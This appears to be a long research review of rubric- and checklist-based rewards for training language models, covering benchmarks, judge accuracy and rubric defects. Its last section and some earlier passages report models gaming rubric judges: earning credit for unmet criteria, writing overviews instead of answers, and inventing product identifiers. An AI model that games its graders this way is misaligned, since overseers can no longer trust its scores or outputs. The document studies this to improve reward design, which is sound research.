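Four small models first answered each request with varying success. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then listed the ways a response could fail, turned them into criteria, and gave each criterion a weight from 0 to 100. The same model scored each response 25 times on each criterion and averaged the scores. If a program could check a criterion, such as whether the response used a keyword, the program's result also counted.

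This work, done at Apple, uses the checklist score to choose training examples instead of using it as a reward in GRPO. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two responses to a request, and the one with the higher score is treated as better. Viswanathan and colleagues keep the 40% of pairs whose scores differ most on at least one criterion. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one.

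The researchers repeated the procedure with other ways of choosing the better response, including two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. The benchmarks IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a response obeys explicit constraints. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general quality by comparing responses with those of another model.

| What chose the better response | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) |
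|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge with a checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison because they use the same judge and the same number of samples. The checklist raised the score on every benchmark, by between 3.6 and 8.0 points. The checking programs contributed some of this gain, but the FollowBench score was still 73.8 without them.

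The table only partly supports the claim in the paper's title. Checklists beat both reward models on the three tests of explicit constraints, but they improved on the original model by only 0.1 points under IFEval's strict scoring. Skywork did better than checklists on Arena-Hard and clearly better on AlpacaEval, where people's general preferences matter more than stated requirements.

The largest gain on FollowBench was for "content" constraints, which narrow what an answer should cover, such as asking the model to consider inflation when it answers a question about interest rates. These scores rose from 60.0 to 66.4, while training with Skywork lowered them to 52.8. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists push the policy to attend to the whole instruction. That is plausible, but the scores for single categories look unstable, since removing the programs, which mostly check simpler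 properties, lowered the content score to 55.2.

Checklists were also worse than the reward models at predicting which response people preferred in most categories of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. On its ordinary chat questions, checklist scores picked the preferred response 90.0% of the time, compared with 96.9% for ArmoRM. Even so, training on ArmoRM's scores didn't improve instruction following more than training on checklist scores did. One possible reason is that DPO needs the score to distinguish between two responses from the same policy, whereas the responses in a benchmark pair may differ in ways the policy's own responses never do.

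In early runs, the policy sometimes earned credit for writing an overview of a response instead of the response itself. Every checklist was therefore given a universal item, at the maximum weight, on whether the response addresses the request directly and suits its context.

Two other experiments also found gains in instruction following. *ARES* (2026) converts documents into questions with rubrics and compares training on these with ordinary next-word training on the documents. The rubric version scored 15.49 points higher on IFEval and 6.41 higher on HealthBench, with only modest differences on tests of knowledge. On a much smaller scale, *Autorubric* trained a 4-billion-parameter model with expert-written criteria for 402 instruction-following prompts. The judge cost about $12 in total. The mean score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and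 then declined.

### Transfer to law, morals and stories

A policy that has only learned to satisfy its training criteria should improve little on unrelated tasks. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this at Amazon with a 32-billion-parameter model trained only on general instructions.

They argue that vague questions produce poor rubrics, so their method rewrites the question before it writes any criteria. One user had asked what testosterone level is safe in men. A simple attempt to make this more specific asked for the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline. All four sampled responses then failed all six criteria, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. The full method starts with key points from the answers of stronger models and builds a scenario around them. In the new version, a sports doctor reviews an Olympic powerlifter whose morning level is 1,450 nanograms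 per decilitre. Ten of the 13 criteria for this question separated the four responses. (It is also no longer the question the user asked.)

Zhang and colleagues used a generator that writes criteria by comparing a stronger model's response with the policy's. They kept only questions on which the policy met 20–50% of the criteria before training. They trained it on 8,000 such questions and tested it on moral reasoning (MoReBench), Chinese legal work (PLawBench) and multi-step puzzles set in stories (MuSR).

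| Training | MoReBench | PLawBench | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.7 | 54.0 | 64.5 |
| Program-checked format constraints | 52.3 | 52.6 | 65.4 |
| Rubrics for the original questions | 53.1 | 56.4 | 64.7 |
| Rubrics for the rewritten questions | 56.6 | 62.8 | 68.8 |

The MuSR result is the strongest evidence of transfer because the score depends on exact matches with known answers, not on a rubric or judge. However, the 4.3-point gain comes from a single run, and rubrics alone weren't enough to produce it. With the original questions, the MuSR score rose by only 0.2 points, and the score on Arena-Hard's hard prompts fell from 71.0 to 68.6. With rewritten questions, the Arena-Hard score rose to 76.5.

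On PLawBench, the trained model improved most at drafting documents (12.6 points) and advising clients (10.7), and least at analysing cases (3.2), which depends heavily on knowledge of statutes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model learned a more structured way of reasoning rather than more law. The differences between tasks support this conclusion, but the scores within case analysis don't, because citing the right statute and reasoning improved by almost the same amount (3.8 and 3.7 points). Even after training, the statute score was only 31.4.

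Despite these gains, the model trained with rubric rewards became worse at following strict format instructions, and its IFEval score fell from 84.0 to 82.3. Training with program-checked constraints instead raised the IFEval score to 89.4 but lowered the Arena-Hard score to 63.8, so neither reward could replace the other.

### Research plans judged by experts

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had people read the trained model's answers, which none of the results above involved. The answers were research plans, which describe how to pursue a research goal before anyone runs an experiment.

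The training data came from 6,872 published machine-learning papers. For each paper, a language model wrote a research goal, a rubric and a reference plan, and a second model kept the rubric's ten best criteria. One goal, for example, is to develop a method that automatically improves the instructions language models receive for using software tools. Half of its criteria restate the goal's requirements, such as full automation, and the other half cover things the goal doesn't mention, such as a rule for when to stop making changes.

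The policy, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, has no access to the rubric. A frozen copy of the same model uses the rubric to judge the policy's plans. It gives credit for a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan also satisfies seven general guidelines, which cover specificity, justification and cost, among other things. Goel and colleagues penalised plans longer than 750 words because plans had grown steadily longer in early runs.

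Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals. Three experts assessed the plans for each goal, at 45 minutes per assessment, for a total of 225 hours.

| Question | Experts favouring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Sound investigation | 72.5% |
| Likely to produce better results | 73.4% |
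| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The experts also rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan, so the model had learned to include what experts consider important. Its average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, but its plans became harder to carry out.

The training records explain this last result. The judge used in training scored the plans as steadily improving on cost and effort, which were among the seven guidelines. Claude-4-Sonnet, a stronger model not used in training, scored the same plans as getting worse, and the human experts agreed with Claude. Writing down a criterion helps little if the judge can't apply it. The two judges' overall scores also diverged from about step 120, so Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100.

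The experts agreed less about individual goals than the headline figure suggests. All three preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original's for two. If every expert simply had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model, whatever the goal, the expected numbers would be 0.7³ × 100 = 34 and 0.3³ × 100 = 3. So although the average preference is clear, the experts showed little sign of a shared view about which plan was better for a given goal. (Tied ratings may have hidden some agreement.)

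Further tests with a smaller policy measured what the specific criteria and general guidelines each contributed. Claude-4-Sonnet graded the plans using both.

| Training | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|
| Original model | 12.0% |
| Imitation of the reference plans | 3.4% |
| General guidelines only | 20.9% |
| Specific criteria only | 19.8% |
| Both | 29.7% |

The combination did much better than either part alone, though the test favours it because a plan earns credit only if it satisfies both. Much of the learning also seems to have been general. A model trained only on medical papers improved its scores on machine-learning goals by 15%. It also did better on preprints from several sciences than the model trained on them.

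### Rubrics in large models and products

The policies discussed so far have at most 32 billion parameters. Developers of much larger models now report using rubrics, but they rarely measure the rubrics' effect separately. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on Ant Group's trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, describes a set of rubrics called RubriX, which covers clarity, coherence, creativity, emotional resonance, instruction following and accuracy. RubriX has versions for writing, translation, long answers, emotional dialogue and other tasks. These criteria are more specific than a single generic rubric, but they are the same for every user who asks for the same kind of task.

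A judge guided by RubriX compares every pair of responses in a group, and the results determine each response's reward. Ling-1T scored 89.4 on WritingBench, ahead of Kimi K2 at 87.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 at 81.0. The report gives no result for training without RubriX, so it is unclear how much the rubrics contributed to that lead.

DeepSeek's reward model both sets the criteria and scores the responses. Its prompt, given in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), tells it to start with general criteria, add others that suit the query, and state their weights before scoring.

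Zhang and colleagues trained Amazon's shopping assistant with different rewards and tested it on 200 conversations. Such measured comparisons are rare in commercial settings.

| Reward | Helpfulness | Repeated recommendations | Invented product identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable rewards only | 54.8 | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Prompt-specific criteria | 69.7 | 13.2% | 29.5% |
| Prompt-specific plus five generic criteria | 68.8 | 1.6% | 7.7% |

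With prompt-specific criteria alone, the assistant became more helpful by this measure, but it also repeated products and invented identifiers much more often. Adding five generic criteria aimed at these faults removed most of them and lowered helpfulness by less than a point. Generic criteria also made up for something the specific ones had missed in Apple's checklists and Meta's research plans.

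### Introducing criteria one at a time

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, November 2026) reports a way to keep improving a model after training with a fixed rubric levels off. In tests on short stories, the reward from a fixed rubric kept climbing, but the trained model's win rate against the original model levelled off within a few hundred steps. Training on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, steadily improved performance on that criterion, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

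Their method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps. A frozen copy of the original model compares the responses in pairs. For criterion m, response i earns the share of the other G − 1 responses that it beats:

$$R_i^{(m)} = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} y_{ij}^{(m)}$$

where y is 1 if the judge prefers i to j and 0 otherwise. Once k criteria are in use (k > 1), the newest carries half the weight and the older ones share the rest:

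$$R_i = \tfrac{1}{2}R_i^{(k)} + \frac{1}{2(k-1)}\sum_{m=1}^{k-1} R_i^{(m)}$$

Suppose a story beats five of seven others on the newest criterion and, on average, three of seven on the older ones. Its reward is ½ × 0.71 + ½ × 0.43 = 0.57. This weighting strongly rewards improvement on the new criterion, but the policy still loses reward if its stories get worse on the old ones.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. They were unanimous on 70.8% of pairs, far above the 38% expected if they had chosen independently at that rate, so these readers largely shared a standard. Only language models compared the new method with a fixed rubric, and on one fiction benchmark they preferred the new method's stories 71.4% of the time.

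For fiction, most of the advantage came from judging in pairs. The model trained with pairwise judging and the whole rubric at once won 69.6% of comparisons with the original model, and adding the gradual schedule raised this to 73.9%. The schedule mattered more on HealthBench, where the rubric was a single list of 13 criteria for all health conversations.

| Reward | Gain on full HealthBench | Gain on consensus subset |
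|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Prompt-specific criteria | 13.5% | 10.5% |
| Shared criteria, added gradually | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Shared criteria, added gradually and judged in pairs | 14.6% | 25.4% |

As in the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, prompt-specific criteria beat the standard fixed rubric. But a shared list of 13 criteria for one domain, introduced gradually, matched the prompt-specific criteria on the full benchmark and did far better on the consensus subset. However, Motwani and colleagues derived the 13 criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, and the consensus criteria are the ones that recur across conversations, so a shared list based on those rubrics was bound to fit that subset well.

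### When a rubric also measures the outcome

A judge's score reflects the quality of a response and also whatever else the judge happens to favour. If training raises quality by Δq and the judge's undeserved credit by Δb, an evaluation with the same judge reports the sum:

$$\Delta s = \Delta q + \Delta b$$

Adding more test prompts cannot separate the two terms. *Rubricon* (2026) still uses the same judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, to train a 9-billion-parameter model on generated rubrics and to test it on physicians' criteria. Two policies tested this way can still be ranked fairly if they exploit the judge equally, but a rubric that leaves more room for exploitation will look like a better rubric.

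Grading with a different judge from the one used in training removes only the bias that the two judges don't share, and the size of the measured gain can depend on which judge is chosen. Claude Sonnet 4, which graded the transfer tests in *QUBRIC*, went out of service before the last experiments, so Zhang and colleagues graded the starting and trained models again with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither Claude model had served as judge in the original training. The trained model still scored higher under the new grader, but the gain fell by about half, from 8.9 points to 4.2 on PLawBench and from 5.5 to 2.6 on Arena-Hard's hard prompts.

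Changing the judge also does not change what the test rewards. Rubrics and benchmarks like HealthBench both mostly give credit for what a response contains, so a policy that learns to cover more points will do better on both, even with a flawless judge. This is a real improvement when the policy adds a missing warning or follows an instruction it had ignored. Results on tests scored by an answer key and expert reviews of the research plans confirm that some of the benefit extends beyond rubric scores.

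Extra coverage may make an answer worse for a user who wanted two sentences, even though the answer would score higher on a shared rubric. An experiment that trains and tests on shared criteria can't detect that loss.

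## Tests of generated criteria against human judgement

Some studies test shared criteria without training a model. Researchers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which people consider one response better, and count how often a judge using a rubric picks that response. If only the rubric changes between runs, any change in accuracy comes from the criteria.

### Human-written and generated criteria

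*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,147 difficult pairs of responses selected from existing preference datasets. In some, the prompt combines several requirements. In others, the worse response looks better, for example because it is at least 1.5 times as long or reaches a plausible answer through faulty reasoning. Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists, keeping only the criteria the annotators agreed on.

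Seven judges compared the responses under three conditions. The table shows four of them, with accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Some judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing because the selection favoured pairs with misleading appearances. Human-written criteria beat generated ones by 22 to 28 percentage points. The survey by Chen and colleagues reports this gain as 27%, which is roughly right in percentage points but wrong as a relative gain. DeepSeek's relative gain, for example, was 47%.

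Zhang and colleagues matched the generated criteria against the human ones to see what the generated rubrics lacked. Suppose annotators wrote five criteria and a model wrote ten, three of which match two of the human criteria. The model's recall, the share of human criteria it matched, is 2/5 = 40%. Its "hallucination rate", the share of its own criteria that match nothing, is 7/10 = 70%. Across five generation methods, recall ranged from 26% to 54% and the hallucination rate from 54% to 76%. The hallucination rate is a harsh measure because it counts a sensible criterion as a hallucination if the annotators left it out.

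The most damaging omissions were criteria for whether the model should do the task as asked. One user wanted Java code to convert SQL queries to MongoDB in "all the cases", which isn't feasible. The human rubric required the response to admit this and define a workable subset. The generated rubric required particular software libraries and full coverage, so the judge preferred a response that falsely claimed to handle everything. Generated rubrics also left out reasons to refuse unsafe requests. On the safety pairs, Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly 25.3% of the time with its own criteria and 91.3% with human ones.

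Generating more rubrics didn't help GPT-4o-mini, which scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. In contrast, Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with just two human criteria per prompt.

The judge made errors even when the criteria were good. One prompt required a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. The judge noted that both responses failed the NFL requirement, then chose the one that met four of the five criteria.

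Human-written rubrics are not always better. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), people compared pairs of rubrics for research questions. The paper's own content rubrics won 70% of their comparisons, rubrics written from a model's own knowledge won 40%, and human-written rubrics won 28%.

### Rubrics that make a judge less accurate

In *RubricBench*, judges at least did better with their own criteria than with none. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. When GPT-4o wrote criteria from the prompt alone, its accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6% to 42.9%.

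JudgeBench tests whether a judge can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one, so that result is weak evidence about human preferences. But accuracy also fell, from 67.1% to 55.2%, on PPE, a set of about 10,200 choices by users of the Chatbot Arena website. Ties may explain part of the drop. A response wins only if its rubric total is strictly higher, so criteria that both responses meet don't help to choose between them.

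The repair first shows the generator eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If more than two of them meet a criterion, the generator splits it into narrower ones. For the question about the red foot after ankle surgery, "explains the cause" might become "explains why the redness appears only when the foot is down". The procedure discards criteria that overlap or that favour a response from a weak model, Llama3-8B, over one from GPT-4o. It stops after 15 rejections. By then, the average rubric has grown from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

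The check against the weak model needs no human labels, but it assumes that the stronger model's response is always better. If the weak model writes shorter responses, a criterion that rewards brevity could fail the check, even though some users want short answers.

Shen and colleagues also adjust the weights, because criteria that measure nearly the same thing shouldn't count as separate evidence. They derive an upper bound on the judge's error rate that falls as the following ratio rises:

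$$\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

Here w holds the weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion points to the better response, and Σ describes how the criteria's errors vary together. If m equally informative criteria have equal weights and every pair has correlation ρ, the ratio equals that of m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent criteria. Twenty criteria with a correlation of 0.5 give the same ratio as 20/10.5 ≈ 1.9 independent ones. The adjustment lowers the weights of correlated criteria. If two of three criteria have a correlation of 0.8 and the third is independent, the weights become about 0.75 for each of the correlated criteria and 1 for the third.

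The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in per cent.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written with sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Refined, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Refined, adjusted weights | 73.3 | 73.7 |

Most of the recovery on both tests came from adding sample responses, but on PPE the judge did better than without a rubric only after refinement. With samples from GPT-4o alone, the full method scored 62.3% on JudgeBench instead of 73.3%, so much of the gain there depended on Gemini's responses, which may simply have contained the correct answers.

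### Scoring criteria or comparing whole responses

A rubric can also lose information when a judge turns a response into points, even if experts wrote the criteria. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview. Legal experts wrote the rubrics, so the study did not directly test generated criteria.

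The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers. The lawyers scored the answers with the rubric on some tasks and compared them in pairs on others. The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well each method recovered the intended order. With three levels, the correlation is 1 for the right order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 for the reverse order. The average over the tasks was 0.150 for rubric scores and 0.908 for pairwise comparisons.

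The gap is much smaller for individual judgments. A single comparison by a lawyer favoured the higher level 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for rubric scores. The correlations exaggerate the gap because they pool many lawyers' judgments on each task, which averages out random errors. Rubric scores separated the levels poorly, in part because about three quarters of comparisons on individual criteria were ties. For example, two memos might both earn the point for listing the client's obligations, though one analyses them better.

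Length complicates the result, because the better answers were usually longer. In 300 further comparisons, Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer. They estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' preference for higher-level answers beyond chance. Without the length effect, higher-level answers would win about 56% of comparisons, close to the rubric's 54.2%. But a longer legal answer may be better because it covers more exceptions, so the length effect may not all be bias.

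*SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, adds that the instructions raised or lowered every aspect of quality together. Real answers often differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are better suited to detecting those differences. The review also cites a study of US exams in which pairwise judging with a rubric matched ordinary rubric scoring. The weakness may therefore come from adding up separate points rather than from using written criteria.

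### Agreement within and between models

In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) asked whether different models judge responses by the same criteria. Using their GER-Eval framework, they had five models write criteria for whole tasks, such as summarising news articles, and then score responses with them. GER-Eval measures overlap with human criteria as the percentage of a model's distinct criteria that correspond to a human one.

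Given only the task description, the models averaged 91% and 87% overlap on two datasets of conversation and assistance, 73% on biomedical summaries and 61% on news summaries. Models therefore often name the same broad qualities as people, such as coherence and relevance. High overlap is easier to reach with such broad qualities than in *RubricBench*, whose criteria are specific to each prompt.

Using their own criteria, the models gave fairly stable scores whether or not they saw examples first. Agreement between the two conditions averaged about 75% on the conversation and assistance datasets and 63% on the summaries. Scores agreed less across models, which is a problem if one model writes a rubric and another applies it. The evidence of stability concerns scores as well as the wording of criteria, a distinction the survey blurs when it says that criteria are consistent within a model and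 diverge between models.

A model's scores can be stable and still differ from people's. When models applied the human criteria, their scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8 to 0.9 for conversation and assistance, 0.5 for news summaries and below 0.3 for biomedical summaries. People and models used the same criteria, so the low correlations reflect how models apply them, especially when they have to check facts.

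Judges can also agree because they share a rubric, so their agreement is weak evidence of quality. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) found that merely sharing a rubric structure accounted for 62% of judges' total agreement. Two judges told to score "clarity" and "depth" may agree because both reward headings and long explanations.

### Which criteria apply and what they measure

A rubric can contain sensible criteria that have no bearing on the prompt. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) audited generic rubrics from six methods. Five derive criteria from human preferences: Inverse CAI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule, CritiQ and their own PReMISE. The sixth, AgentEval, works from a task description.

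Applicability is the average share of criteria that apply to a prompt. If 12 of a rubric's 20 criteria apply to a request for a poem, its applicability for that prompt is 60%. Effective dimensionality estimates how many independent things the criteria measure, based on how their scores vary together. For example, if "clear", "easy to follow" and "well organised" always receive the same score while "cites sources" varies independently, the four criteria measure two dimensions.

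The first two columns come from one preference dataset, and accuracy is an average over four datasets and three judges.

| Source of the rubric | Applicability | Effective dimensions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 63% | 4 | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3% | 10 | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 40% | 18 | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 75% | 7 | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 82% | 3 | 68.2% |
| PReMISE, as first generated | 58% | 15 | 65.0% |
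| PReMISE, after selection | 34% | 11 | 68.6% |

Neither broad applicability nor a large number of dimensions predicts accuracy. Auto-Rubric had the highest accuracy, although fewer than one of its 20 criteria applies to a typical prompt, so the judge probably relied mostly on its own impression. The first PReMISE rubric had both properties and the lowest accuracy.

Roy and colleagues improved it by dropping criteria that didn't reliably favour the response people had chosen. They give length and brevity as examples of qualities that distinguish many pairs but match people's choices only about half the time. An even split could mean that nobody cares about length, or that some people or prompts call for long answers and others for short ones. In the second case, dropping the criterion removes something that matters to individual users.

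Many prompt-specific criteria also fail to distinguish between responses. In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) generated 14,450 criteria for 104 financial questions and applied them to reports from ten systems. They kept a criterion only if three judges agreed on the verdict for each of the ten reports, which left 25.5%. They then removed criteria on which every report received the same verdict, leaving 18% of the original set. Almost all the criteria removed in this step were met by every report.

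Poor verdicts by the judges don't seem to be the main reason for these losses. On a sample of verdicts, the judges agreed with financial analysts 84.8% of the time on average, slightly more often than the analysts agreed with one another (81.1%). Choosing useful criteria may be harder than applying them. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) similarly argues that the limit in legal work is ranking candidate criteria rather than generating them.

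*Rubricon* offers a further sign that generated rubrics separate responses weakly. It scored the *RubricBench* pairs with six kinds of generated rubric, and the two responses' scores differed by more than 0.10 in only 46% to 62% of comparisons.

### A list of rubric defects

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RIFT, a taxonomy of nine ways a rubric can fail. The table illustrates them with invented criteria for the Lisbon trip, which has a budget of 900 euros and no car.

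| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The plan is charming" |
| Ungrounded verification | "All ticket prices are correct", with no price list for the judge |
| Several requirements in one item | "The plan stays within budget and names every tram line" |
| Missing criteria | No item checks that the family can manage without a car |
| Misalignment | Points for a history of Portuguese tiles |
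| Rigidity | The plan must use tram 28 |
| Redundancy | Three items reward staying under 900 euros |
| Hackability | One point for every attraction mentioned |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Rain alternatives count for more than the budget |

*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, uses a version of the list that also includes "low signal", meaning that a rubric gives nearly equal scores to responses of different quality. The criteria that every financial report met would contribute to this defect.

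To measure whether a criterion belongs in a rubric, Aich and colleagues borrow a ratio from educational testing. If n of N experts call criterion i essential, its content validity ratio is

$$\mathrm{CVR}_i = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

A criterion's ratio is 0.6 if four of the five experts vote for it and −0.6 if only one does. In 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, criteria with lower ratios tended to have higher weights, so a response could fail an essential requirement and still score well. The experts who voted were personas simulated by GPT-5.5, so the result shows that human authors and a language model disagreed about what mattered, but not who was right.

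Asking a model to inspect a rubric is also a weak safeguard. The researchers introduced defects into sound rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the defect or say there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the intact rubrics as sound. A statistical classifier identified the defect with 75.0% accuracy, but it could compare each damaged rubric with the original.

### When a rubric helps the judge

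The poor results for generated criteria seem to conflict with the training experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, where rubrics helped a small judge considerably. The main difference is that their medical rubrics drew on reference answers, which added information that a judge can't get by writing criteria from the prompt alone. In *RubricBench*, GPT-4o-mini with human criteria beat every larger judge that used criteria it had written itself.

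Roy and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, the smallest of their three judges, predicted preferences less accurately with the rubric they selected than with no rubric. The rubric's criteria were generic, so they couldn't supply facts about a particular question.

The comparison also depends on how well the judge does without criteria. The *RubricBench* pairs often mislead a judge that relies on overall impressions, so even imperfect criteria can help by directing its attention elsewhere. On the more ordinary choices in PPE, GPT-4o's overall impression was already right 67.1% of the time, and criteria written from the prompt alone replaced that impression with a narrower test.

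Rubrics therefore work best when quality depends on facts or requirements that someone can list in advance, and the responses differ on them. They work less well when both responses cover the same points but differ in the quality of their analysis. If a request is impossible, unsafe or unclear, a rubric that assumes the model should comply can lead the judge to prefer the worse response, and using a larger judge model doesn't necessarily prevent this.

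### Whose judgement counts as correct

These tests compare criteria with an expert's judgement, a consensus, an intended quality level or votes pooled from many people. None of them measures whether the criteria suit a particular user. If 70% of users prefer response A and 30% prefer B, a rubric that always favours A matches the majority choice every time but is wrong for 30% of users.

Such errors are especially hard to see in *RubricBench*, because the reviewer removed subjective criteria and those on which the annotators differed. In one prompt, the user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to ask for the rate and rules out a calculation based on a guess. That is sensible for someone making a financial decision, but a user who wanted a rough idea might prefer the rejected response, which assumes 3%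 and gives a figure.

Experts also disagree with each other. In *JudgmentBench*, a lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, although they generally saw different versions of the answers. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* found that adding expert knowledge to rubrics increased agreement between judges in education and academic work but reduced it in subjective domains. It attributes the reduction to genuine differences in how people can evaluate a response.

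PPE comes closest to measuring individual preferences because it records what users chose for themselves. But its accuracy figure is an average over all users, and the judge receives no information about who voted. With the best rubric, the judge's choices differed from about 26% of the votes, and the test doesn't show which of these mismatches came from careless clicks, mistakes by the judge, or users who wanted something else.

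## What models learn to exploit in a rubric reward

A rubric can identify the better of two existing responses and still fail as a reward, because training searches for new responses that score highly. The judge may give credit for a criterion that a response doesn't meet, or it may apply every criterion correctly while responses get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. On the question about the red foot after ankle surgery, a policy might earn the points for warning signs with a vague sentence about seeing a doctor, which is a judge error. Or it might list every warning sign correctly and then add a false claim that no criterion checks, which is a gap in the rubric.

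Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Gunjal and colleagues, also at Scale AI, had earlier reported gains with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and testing.

### Separating judge errors from gaps in the rubric

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub. They ran the training twice in each domain and changed only the judge, using GPT-4o-mini as the weak one and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses but was not used in training.

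Before training, they compared the two judges' verdicts with the panel's majority on 1,000 prompts per domain.

| Judge and domain | Same verdict as panel | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

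Wrong acceptances are the more dangerous kind, because training makes whatever earns credit more common.

Two comparisons then separate judging errors from flaws in the rubric. If the training judge and the panel reach different verdicts on the same response using the same rubric, the cause must be the judging. If the panel's models prefer one response with the rubric and the other without it, the cause is probably the rubric.

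### Credit for criteria the response does not meet

To track judge errors, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 training steps for criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of this new credit that all three panel models reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums run over all criteria for all test prompts. N is 1 if the training judge has newly credited a criterion, J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and w is its weight. Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria for a reply to the ankle question, worth 10, 6 and 4 points. All three panel models reject the 6-point criterion, and two of them reject the 4-point one. The rate is 6/20 = 30%. The 4-point criterion is left out of the numerator because the panel isn't unanimous, so the measure tends to be too low.

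| Domain | Weak judge, first to last checkpoint | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was wrong. With the strong judge, the share of new credit that was wrong showed no upward trend.

The rate can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge more. If genuine gains fall from 10 points per checkpoint to 3 while mistaken credit stays at 6, the rate rises from 38% to 67%. But in the medical run with the weak judge, response quality also fell. The reward computed from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450, while the training judge's scores kept climbing. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the same policy improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%. Training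 with the weak judge still produced a real improvement, but the last 250 steps undid about a fifth of the HealthBench gain. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%.

Larger policies were no safer. With 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

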